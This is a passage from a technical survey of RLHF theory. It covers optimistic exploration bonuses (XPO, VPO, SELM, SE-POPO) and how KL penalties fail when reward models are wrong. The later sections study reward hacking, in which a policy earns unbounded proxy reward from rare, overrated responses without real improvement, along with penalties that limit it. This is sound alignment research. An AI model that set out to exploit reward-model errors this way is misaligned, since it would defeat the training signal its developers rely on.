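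Finally, Swamy and colleagues varied the number of human comparisons. Online training kept a lead of about 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate even on small fractions of the dataset. The hypothesis predicts that the lead would disappear with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the policy completely. They infer that summarization needs far more comparisons than their dataset contains, but no experiment has yet reached the point where the lead should start to shrink.

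## Optimism as a way to explore (2024–2025)

Online training collects feedback only on responses that the current policy produces. If the best response is very rare under the reference policy, the learner may never discover that it is good. Optimistic methods treat poorly tested responses as promising until feedback shows otherwise. With a KL penalty, optimism requires only one extra term in DPO's loss.

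### When sampling misses the best response

Suppose the reference policy almost always gives answer A, with reward 0, and gives answer B, with reward 1, once in a million responses. At beta = 0.05, the regularized optimum gives B 99.8% of the time, and the reference's regularized objective is 0.31 below the optimum. Online DPO samples two responses from the current policy in each round, gets a preference label and refits. Comparing A with itself gives no information, so a policy that starts at the reference stays there until B appears. After 100,000 rounds, there is still an 82% chance that B has never appeared.

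Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can happen even with only two possible responses. For any beta below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy for which online DPO can keep a gap of at least 1/8 for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at beta = 0.01. The probability of this failure doesn't shrink as beta gets smaller.

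### Turning optimism into a loss

An optimistic learner acts on the most favourable reward function that still fits its data reasonably well. The policy earns a high reward if that function is right, and otherwise the new labels help correct the function.

Let $\ell(r)$ be the misfit to the comparisons and $J^*(r)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z]$ the best regularized value attainable under reward $r$. The learner minimizes $\ell(r)-\alpha J^*(r)$, which is the pessimistic objective of offline VPO with the sign of the second term reversed. As in VPO, the average reward under a calibration policy $\nu$ is fixed at zero. Writing the reward in terms of the policy then gives $J^*(r)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\nu}[\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$, where $\pi_r$ is the regularized optimum for $r$, so up to a constant the objective becomes

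$$\text{DPO loss}\;+\;\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\nu}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The new term lowers the probability of the calibration policy's typical responses as far as the labels permit. In the example, let $\nu$ be the reference and suppose rewards can differ by at most 1. With no data on B, the optimistic fit puts B's reward 1 above A's, so the next policy outputs B 99.8% of the time. If B is worse than A, it loses most comparisons with A, and the labels eventually outweigh the bonus.

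### XPO and its guarantee

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) uses the reference as the calibration policy. In each round, it samples one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference, and gets a label for the pair. It then minimizes

$$\text{DPO loss}\;+\;\alpha\sum_{i\le t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\alpha$ now absorbs $\beta$. Apart from the source of the second response, this sum is the only change to online DPO.

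The proof starts from an exact formula for the regularized gap. Let $\hat r_\pi=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ be the policy's implied reward. Then

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi^*}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r_\pi-r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r_\pi-r^*].$$

The second term on the right is $-J_\beta(\pi)$, and the other two add up to $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z]$, the optimal value. XPO's bonus pushes down the first term. The last two terms measure the policy's error in predicting the reward difference between one of its own responses and one from the reference, the kind of pair XPO collects.

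The labels control this error only on responses from earlier policies, so the proof also has to limit how often a new policy can produce something unfamiliar. It does so through coverability, which for one prompt is

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\min_\mu\,\max_{y,\;\pi\in\Pi}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

All-policy concentrability is the same ratio with $\mu$ fixed at the reference. In the example, concentrability is a million but coverability is at most 2, because $\mu$ can give A and B equal probability. If $R$ is the reward range and $V$ bounds the implied rewards, XPO's best policy after $T$ rounds has a gap of at most order

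$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Apart from these factors, the number of rounds grows like $1/\epsilon^2$, with no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

For a class that contains every policy, however, coverability equals the number of responses, which is enormous for text, so the guarantee is useful only if the network's policies are closely related. The guarantee also assumes that the learner minimizes the loss exactly, but the bonus makes the loss non-convex even for policies with linear logits. Xie and colleagues expect the minimization to become harder as beta shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

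### VPO and SELM

Two other groups independently proposed almost the same bonus at about the same time. The online version of VPO, by Cen and colleagues, allows any fixed calibration policy and samples both responses from the current policy. For linear rewards in $d$ dimensions, its regret is at most of order

$$e^{R+R/(2\beta)}\sqrt{\kappa_\nu\, d\,T},$$

where $\kappa_\nu$ is the largest ratio of the calibration policy's probabilities to the reference's. (Here $R$ is twice their bound on the size of the parameters.) With $R=1$, the exponential factor is about 400 at beta = 0.1 and about $10^{22}$ at beta = 0.01, so the guarantee is weakest exactly where passive sampling fails.

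In simulated problems with 10 and 50 responses, VPO had slightly higher regret than plain maximum likelihood for the first 100 rounds and lower regret later. But these tests used beta = 1 and beta = 5. In the smaller problem, the reference policy also gave every response a probability of at least about 4%, so there was no rare response to discover.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) start *Self-Exploring Language Models* from a bonus for the highest reward any response might have. They measure that reward relative to the reference policy's average and add a KL penalty, which leads to the same term as in XPO. Their method, SELM, resets the reference to the latest policy after each round. They prove a regret bound using the technique of Xie and colleagues, for an algorithm closer to XPO than to the one in their experiments. The bound is exponential in the largest log-ratio between a policy and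 the reference, which can be as large as $R/\beta$ for the regularized optimum.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that SELM explores selectively, because its bonus lowers the probability of responses with low implied reward. Their theorem defines a policy proportional to $\pi\,e^{-\hat r_\pi/\beta}$, which favours those low-reward responses. Substituting the formula for $\hat r_\pi$ shows that this policy is always the reference policy. The theorem therefore shows only that the bonus pushes the model away from the reference, and the model still has to learn from the labels which other responses are good.

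### Removing the exponential dependence on reward range

XPO's bound still contains $e^{2R}$, which comes from the flat ends of the logistic function. Xie and colleagues considered this dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can avoid it by choosing better responses to compare against, because good responses are much easier to tell apart when compared with one another than when each is compared with a bad response.

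Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in stages. Within a stage, a fixed policy supplies the second response of every pair, and the bonus rewards a high predicted probability of beating that policy. The output of each stage supplies the opponents for the next. For an opponent $y'$ and a response $y$ at most 1 better than it, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$r^*(y^*)-r^*(y)\le 20R\,\big[P(y^*\text{ beats }y')-P(y\text{ beats }y')\big],$$

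where $y^*$ is the best response. Learning to win almost as often as the best response therefore gives nearly the best reward, with a factor linear in $R$. Early opponents may be too weak for this inequality to apply. But the best response then beats them almost every time, so a policy that wins nearly as often must also be better than they are by at least a constant amount. About $R$ stages are enough to reach strong opponents.

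The total number of samples is of order $dR^7\log|\mathcal R|/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features describing a pair and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. At $R=10$, $R^7$ is ten million, while the square of XPO's exponential factor is about $2\times10^{17}$. The two bounds aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues measure plain expected reward, let beta shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$, and assume that preference probabilities are linear in those features.

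The algorithm in their experiments is closer to XPO than this theory suggests. The full bonus needs fresh samples from the policy at every gradient step, which was too slow, so they kept only the part that depends on the opponent's responses. Like XPO's bonus, that part lowers $\log\pi(y')$, but it does so inside a logistic function. They prove that dropping the other part does little harm when $\beta$ is small enough.

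### Which pairs to compare

Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the earlier methods can fail because they compare the wrong responses. In their counterexample to VPO, one response has reward 1 and two have reward 0, the reference policy is uniform, and the calibration policy favours the good response. If the first pair doesn't include the good response, the bonus inflates the estimated rewards of the two bad ones. The next policy then gives the good response a probability of at most $e^{-R/\beta}$, where $R$ is now the largest reward the learner considers possible. The learner keeps comparing the two bad responses, which gives no information about the good one. With probability at least 16%, the gap stays above 1/2 for $\tfrac12e^{R/\beta}$ rounds, or about 11,000 when $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

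Sampling from the reference would have produced the good response a third of the time, so optimism is harmful in this case. However, the example doesn't cover a calibration policy equal to the reference, which Cen and colleagues used in their simulations.

The second example concerns XPO's protocol, which compares the current policy's response with one from the reference. Li and Yan say SELM also uses this protocol. The reference nearly always gives a response with reward 0, while two rare responses have rewards $R$ and $R-2$. Both rare responses almost always beat the common one, so the labels don't show which of the two is better. With probability at least 1/64, the gap stays above 0.01 for a number of rounds that can grow like $e^R$. These constants are small, but the example shows that XPO's exponential dependence on $R$ isn't just an artefact of the proof.

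Li and Yan instead compare responses from the two latest policies and use the latest one as the calibration policy. Their regret bound grows like

$$\kappa^\beta\,T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)},$$

times a polynomial in the reward range and the number of responses. Here $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which the reference favours a clearly worse response over a better one. With $\kappa$ equal to a million and beta = 0.1, $\kappa^\beta$ is only about 4.

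The exponent comes from a mismatch between what people reveal and what the policy samples. Suppose the worse response of a pair wins with probability $p\approx e^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward difference. Ignoring constants and the reference odds, the regularized policy gives the worse response odds of about $e^{-\Delta/\beta}=p^{1/\beta}$, so the pair comes up about $N\approx Tp^{1/\beta}$ times. With a bonus of weight $\alpha$, the estimate of $\Delta$ can remain badly wrong only while $p$ is below about $\alpha/N$. Combining the two gives

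$$N\lesssim T^{\beta/(\beta+1)}\,\alpha^{1/(\beta+1)}.$$

Another part of the regret is of order $T/\alpha$. Choosing $\alpha=T^{1/(\beta+2)}$ makes the two equal, at $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$.

As beta approaches zero, the regret bound approaches the usual $\sqrt T$. At beta = 1 it is $T^{2/3}$, so reaching an average gap of 0.01 takes about a million rounds instead of 10,000, ignoring other factors. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors requires some slowdown of this kind, but they leave open whether their rate is optimal. Later analyses obtain logarithmic regret for the regularized objective, some of them without a bonus. Li and Yan's theorem also covers only a single prompt with a separate reward for every response. Its bound is polynomial in the number of possible responses, which grows exponentially with length, so it doesn't help with long text.

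### Does the bonus favour familiar responses?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that existing bonuses don't encourage exploration. They call a bonus optimistic if it creates a stronger incentive to raise the probability of responses that earlier policies rarely sampled. In practice, they use the reference policy's probabilities to judge how rare a response is. They prove that adding $\max_\pi J_\beta(\pi)$ to the reward-fitting objective leaves the set of learned policies unchanged.

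This result applies to the bonus without calibration, where the learner can raise $\beta\log Z$ by adding a constant to all rewards without changing the fit or the policy. VPO's calibration prevents this, and SELM prevents it by measuring rewards relative to the reference. When the reference is the calibration policy, the derivative of the bonus with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $-\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. For a given $\pi(y)$, the derivative is less negative when the reference rarely gives the response, so the calibrated bonus meets the definition of optimism that Li and colleagues propose.

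Their criticism applies more strongly to other penalties. If forward KL replaces reverse KL, the uncalibrated bonus becomes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$ up to constants, and maximizing it pulls the policy back to the reference. Li and colleagues correct this by adjusting the reward in a way that depends on the reference. They report that their best variant outperforms several earlier bonuses and samples more responses that the reference rarely gives.

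A definition based on the reference still uses rarity as a substitute for uncertainty. A bonus tied to a fixed reference continues to favour a response that is rare under that reference, even after later policies have tested it well.

### Gains over strong baselines

Zhang, Xie, Chen and their colleagues all tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used other models to label the responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds.

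| Experiment | Starting model | Iterative DPO | With a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 22.2% | 24.3% (SELM) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.2% | 34.7% (SELM) |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuned | 27.3% | 29.4% (XPO) |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuned | 36.1% | 38.2% (XPO), 40.1% (SE-POPO) |

Iterative DPO, which collects a large batch of pairs in each round, is a strong baseline. Zhang and colleagues tuned its settings by grid search and reused them for SELM. They report that SELM raised Zephyr's win rate by 16 points over the supervised model, but iterative DPO alone raised it by 14. In most comparisons, adding a bonus raises the win rate by about 2 points more than iterative DPO alone. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with another random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points,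 so their own result could be noise. However, win rates improved consistently across experiments, which makes a small real benefit more likely.

A simpler way to explore does about as well as XPO. Xie and colleagues compared XPO with an existing model trained on pairs made from the best and worst of eight sampled responses to each prompt. That model used four times as many generated responses as XPO. It scored higher on AlpacaEval, at 31.7%, but lower on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, at 23.1% against XPO's 27.2%.

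Chen and colleagues consider public benchmarks a poor guide because the benchmarks' judge differs from the model that supplied the training labels. When that model judged answers to new prompts from the training distribution, the win rates were 72.4% for DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO. Their models trained with a bonus also wrote slightly longer answers than the DPO model, which they attribute to the bonus.

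## What the penalty guarantees when the reward is wrong (2024–2026)

An exploring learner corrects its reward model with new labels. Developers who can't afford new labels often rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from a faulty reward model. But if the reward model's errors have heavy tails, a policy can earn unlimited proxy reward without getting any better, even with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Even when rewards are bounded, a policy with a small KL divergence can make a rare, overrated response thousands of times more likely. Stronger guarantees require a different penalty or an assumption about the errors.

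### Heavy-tailed rewards

The square-root limit on reward gains assumes that rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Suppose instead that, under the reference policy, the proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-a}$ for every $t\ge1$, with $a>1$ so that the mean is finite. Let a new policy put probability $t^{-1/2}$ on the responses with proxy rewards above $t$ and otherwise keep the reference's proportions. Then

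$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le t^{-1/2}\log\frac{t^{-1/2}}{t^{-a}}=\Big(a-\frac12\Big)\frac{\log t}{\sqrt t},\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]\ge t^{-1/2}\cdot t=\sqrt t.$$

As $t$ grows, the KL divergence shrinks to zero and the proxy reward grows without limit. The table uses $a=2$, which gives the reference policy an average proxy reward of 2.

| $t$ | Probability above $t$ under the new policy | KL to reference | Average proxy reward |
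|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.596 | 21.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.128 | 202 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 2,002 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 20,002 |

If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most the probability in the second column. The policy in the last row has 10,000 times the reference's proxy reward and almost exactly the same true reward.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, where heavy-tailed means that the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-st}$. Their proof moves a probability of $c/t$ above $t$, which raises the mean by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/P(\hat r>t))$, which vanishes as $t$ grows because heavy tails make the logarithm grow more slowly than $t$.

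No value of beta prevents this, because for a heavy-tailed reward the normalizer $Z$ is infinite, so the regularized objective has no maximum and the formula for the optimal policy doesn't apply. However, the theorem shows only that useless policies with high scores exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that, with a fixed beta, KL and proxy reward would more likely both grow without limit, perhaps along with true reward. They are more worried about recipes that adjust beta to hold the KL divergence at a target. A policy can then raise its score within the same KL limit by making rare exploits more extreme, which leaves little incentive to diverge in ways that improve real quality.

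Capping the proxy reward removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error if the true reward is also heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system that learns from capped profits has no incentive to avoid very large losses.

### Light tails and independent errors

When tails are light, the outcome depends on how the errors relate to the true reward. Write the proxy as $\hat r=r^*+u$ and suppose that the error $u$ is independent of $r^*$ under the reference policy. The weight in the formula for the optimum then splits into two factors,

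$$e^{\hat r/\beta}=e^{r^*/\beta}\,e^{u/\beta}.$$

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and let β be the coefficient of the KL penalty. If exp(true reward/β) and exp(error/β) both have finite averages under the reference policy, the true reward has the same distribution whether the policy is optimized for the proxy or for the true reward at that β. The error increases the KL divergence without changing this distribution. If the true reward and the error are normal with equal variances, optimizing the proxy gains 71% as much true reward as optimizing the true reward would at the same KL divergence.

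Kwa and colleagues state a theorem that the average true reward grows without limit as beta shrinks, provided that the true reward has no upper bound. The theorem as printed does not assume that the error is independent of the true reward, although they say in their discussion that this assumption is necessary. Without it, the error could be $-2r^*$, making the proxy $-r^*$.

It isn't enough for the proxy to be right on average. Suppose the true reward is standard normal, and the proxy adds a normal error with standard deviation 2, but only to responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1. At every level of true reward, the average error is zero. The highest scores nevertheless come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. As beta shrinks, the average true reward therefore approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues use this example for a policy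 that keeps only responses scoring above a rising threshold. They state the limit as 0, but there too it is 1.)

### The tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were ambiguous, with a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution.

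Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also ran a gradient-guided search for sequences with very high scores. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only 0.019 in proxy reward, far less than best-of-n would gain at the same divergence.

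These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for these two models but don't rule it out, since the search covered a tiny part of the space and 30,000 samples give little information about rarer events. They also don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, because light-tailed, independent errors don't make true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors in practice depend on the true reward.

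### Small KL, large probability ratios

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, identify a weakness that remains when rewards are bounded. Suppose the reference gives a response with probability one in a million and a new policy gives it 1% of the time. The probability ratio is 10,000, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio. The chi-squared divergence, which squares the ratio, is 50:

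$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\right)^2\right].$$

The squared ratio matters because it limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error on the reference's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|\hat r-r^*|\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]=1+2\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

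In the example, $C^\pi$ is 101, so the average error can be ten times as large under the new policy. However small the KL divergence is, $C^\pi$ can be arbitrarily large if some responses are rare enough.

A chi-squared penalty with weight $\beta$ grows faster than the possible error. The policy's proxy reward can exceed its true reward by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$, and the penalty is $\beta(C^\pi-1)/2$. For every value of $C^\pi$,

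$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}-\frac{\beta}{2}C^\pi\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The penalized proxy objective can overestimate a policy's value by only a small, fixed amount, however far the policy moves from the reference policy. The penalty is therefore a form of pessimism that doesn't require the learner to construct a confidence set.

### The optimum under other divergences

KL and chi-squared are both f-divergences, which have the form $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$ for a convex function $f$. Setting the derivative of the penalized objective with respect to each probability to zero gives

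$$r(x,y)=\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\lambda(x),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The choice of $f$ determines how strongly the optimum favours high rewards. Let $R$ be the reward range.

| Penalty | $f(z)$ | $f'(z)$ | Largest possible ratio to the reference |
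|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $z\log z$ | $1+\log z$ | $e^{R/\beta}$ |
| Chi-squared | $\frac12(z-1)^2$ | $z-1$ | $1+R/\beta$ |
| Both, equally weighted | $\frac12(z-1)^2+z\log z$ | $z+\log z$ | of order $1+R/\beta$ |

With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, switching from KL to chi-squared lowers the bound from about 22,000 to 11. The pure chi-squared optimum can give a response zero probability, and then the formula no longer recovers that response's reward from the policy. Huang and colleagues keep a KL term to avoid this. Their method, χPO, is DPO with a different link function, the function that turns probability ratios into implied rewards. It replaces $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ with

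$$\beta\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]$$

and clips the difference between the two responses' implied rewards to the range from $-2R$ to $2R$.

They prove that, with a suitable beta, χPO's expected true reward falls short of any comparison policy $\pi'$ by at most order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'}\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $V$ a bound on differences in implied reward. Unlike DPO's guarantee, this one needs data that cover only the comparison policy. The best beta depends on $C^{\pi'}$, which is unknown. A default choice replaces $C^{\pi'}$ with its square.

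The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains the optimum for the combined penalty. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee success from single-policy coverage alone. They also show that adding an SFT loss to DPO, as VPO does, doesn't give single-policy guarantees unless the policy class is convex, and neural network policy classes aren't convex.

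### A worked example with a mistaken reward

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt. For a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, their example has a safe answer with reward 0.5 and reference probability 50%, and two rare answers with reference probability 0.05% each. The learner knows that one rare answer has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. All remaining answers have reward 0. In about 13.5% of datasets, neither rare answer appears, so the learner can't tell from the data which one is good. The table shows what happens when it guesses wrong, with losses measured in true reward relative to always giving the safe answer.

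| Beta | DPO: probability of the overrated answer | DPO: loss | χPO: probability of the overrated answer | χPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.030 | 0.2% | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 0.067 | 0.3% | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.478 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 0.500 | 1.2% | 0.006 |

DPO and χPO start from the same mistaken reward. DPO needs a large beta to avoid the overrated answer, but a large beta also leaves more probability on the worthless answers. χPO can use a small beta safely, and its smallest loss is about a tenth of DPO's.

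At beta = 0.05, DPO also cuts the safe answer's probability from 50% to 4%, although that answer wins most of its comparisons in the data. This may be another reason DPO often makes preferred responses less likely.

In this example, DPO's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ when beta is set to $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so the example doesn't show that DPO fails at every beta. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction for that claim.

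### Best-of-n with a mistaken reward

Best-of-n has no penalty, so $n$ alone controls how strongly it optimizes. With the same mistaken reward, it returns the overrated answer whenever that answer appears among the samples. As $n$ grows, the true reward first rises and then falls almost to zero. Best-of-10 gets 0.497 because its samples almost always include the safe answer and almost never include the overrated one. Best-of-1,000 gets 0.303, and best-of-10,000 gets only 0.003.

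Rejection sampling with a chi-squared penalty prevents this decline. It draws a response from the reference and accepts it with probability proportional to the ratio of its probability under the chi-squared optimum to its probability under the reference. This ratio is $1+(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta$, or zero if that is negative. In the example at $\beta = 0.05$, rejection sampling needs about 12 draws per accepted answer, returns the overrated answer 0.6% of the time and earns 0.497. Best-of-$n$ does just as well at $n = 10$, but only if one knows to stop near there, whereas extra draws in rejection sampling don't change the distribution of accepted answers. However, $\lambda$ must be estimated from samples, and $\beta$ still needs tuning.

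Heavy-tailed errors can cause the same failure without KL regularization. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that keeps only responses with proxy scores above a threshold, much as best-of-n does for large $n$. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

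Laidlaw et al. (2025) assume only that the proxy and true rewards have correlation $\rho$ over the reference policy's responses. They define reward hacking as true reward falling below the reference policy's level, and penalize the square root of the chi-squared divergence to prevent it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead optimizes for the worst case among true rewards with the assumed correlation.

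The worst case has a simple form. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and call them $\tilde r$ for the proxy and $\tilde r^*$ for the true reward. Then

$$\tilde r^*=\rho\,\tilde r+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,w,$$

where $w$ has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy but otherwise arbitrary. The most harmful $w$ is low exactly where the policy has raised probabilities in ways that the proxy reward doesn't explain. This gives

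$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r^*]\ge\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{2\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]^2}.$$

Liu and colleagues maximize the right-hand side. The last square root is zero for policies of the form $\pi=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(1+c\,\tilde r)$, the linear reweighting that a chi-squared penalty produces. For these policies, the true reward rises by exactly $c\rho$ standard deviations, regardless of the errors on individual responses. $c$ must be small enough to keep every probability nonnegative.

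A KL penalty has no such property. In the four-answer example, the mistaken and true rewards have a correlation of 0.992 under the reference, but at beta = 0.05 the KL-regularized optimum still gives the overrated answer 96% of the time. Linear reweighting with $c=1$ gives that answer 0.2% of the time and raises the true reward from 0.25 to 0.499.

The correlation is easier to estimate than the reward of every unusual response, because ordinary samples from the reference are enough in principle. But there is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples contain neither rare answer. The estimated correlation is then exactly 1, so the penalty disappears and the policy that maximizes the objective always gives the overrated answer. Cautious use therefore requires assuming a correlation lower than the estimate.

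Liu and colleagues tested their method in five environments modelled on real problems and report better worst-case rewards than the method of Laidlaw and co-workers in all five. Average reward was also higher, and less variable, across a wide range of correlations. This second result is more informative because their method optimizes worst-case reward.

### Minimizing regret over plausible rewards

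Optimizing for the worst case can be too cautious. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026), the policy instead minimizes its worst regret, which here means its shortfall from the best policy under the same plausible reward. The assumption is that, for each prompt, the errors on all responses have absolute values summing to at most $\delta$. The worst regret occurs when the whole error falls on one underrated response, and it equals

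$$\delta+\max_y\big[\hat r(y)-\delta\,\pi(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r].$$

The solution spreads probability over responses with nearly the highest scores and gives none to those with much lower scores. For example, if three responses have proxy rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, and $\delta=0.5$, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Maximizing the worst-case reward instead gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, because the worst case lowers the reward of whichever response is likeliest. As $\delta$ grows, both solutions approach a uniform distribution over all possible responses, including nonsense, because neither objective refers to the pretrained model.

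Wang and colleagues prove that when the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the regret-based policy earns at least as much true reward as the one based on worst-case reward. This is a weak reason to prefer the regret-based policy, because always choosing the top-ranked response would then do better than either. Their regret bound depends on how much plausible policies differ in their coverage of the response space, while the bound for worst-case reward depends on the coverage of one policy. The regret bound can be much smaller when the plausible policies are similar.

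The practical version of the method adds a bonus to the rewards in GRPO and lets $\delta$ grow with the KL divergence from the initial policy. In the experiment, a small reward model supplied the rewards for training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger reward model measured true quality. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs.

| Method | Highest gold reward during training | KL at that point |
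|---|---|---|
| Regret-based | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |

These are averages over five runs. The training losses had no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new bonus beats a well-tuned penalty. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to choose the initial $\delta$ and other settings, but not to update the policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on large policy gradients, but its theory covers Gaussian policies and not text.

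### Choosing which responses to label

If experts can label a few responses before training, the choice of responses matters more than it would for an ordinary accuracy test. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study how to spend such a budget on correcting an automated judge. Let $r$ be the corrected reward. Consider the path of rewards $r_t=(1-t)\,r+t\,r^*$, and let $\pi_t$ be the KL-regularized optimum for $r_t$. These optima are exponential tilts of the reference, and the second derivative of $\beta\log Z$ along the path is the variance of $r^*-r$ under $\pi_t$, divided by $\beta$. For one prompt, integrating it gives an exact expression for the regularized gap of $\pi_0$, the policy trained on the corrected reward:

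$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi_0)=\frac1\beta\int_0^1(1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(r^*-r)\,dt.$$

If the labelled responses come from a distribution $q$, the gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\left(\max_{t,\,y}\frac{\pi_t(y)}{q(y)}\right)\mathrm{Var}_q(r^*-r).$$

A good choice of $q$ must therefore cover every policy on the path, and the reference often does this poorly.

The true reward is unknown, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both it and the corrected reward stay close to the original judge. Their differences from the judge must have limited variance under $\pi_j$, the policy that training on the uncorrected judge would produce, and a limited range $S$. For each response, they find the highest probability that any reward meeting these conditions could give it, and they sample responses in proportion to these values. This distribution, the envelope, has the smallest possible worst-case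 value of the ratio in the bound. One can sample from it by drawing from $\pi_j$ and rejecting some responses.

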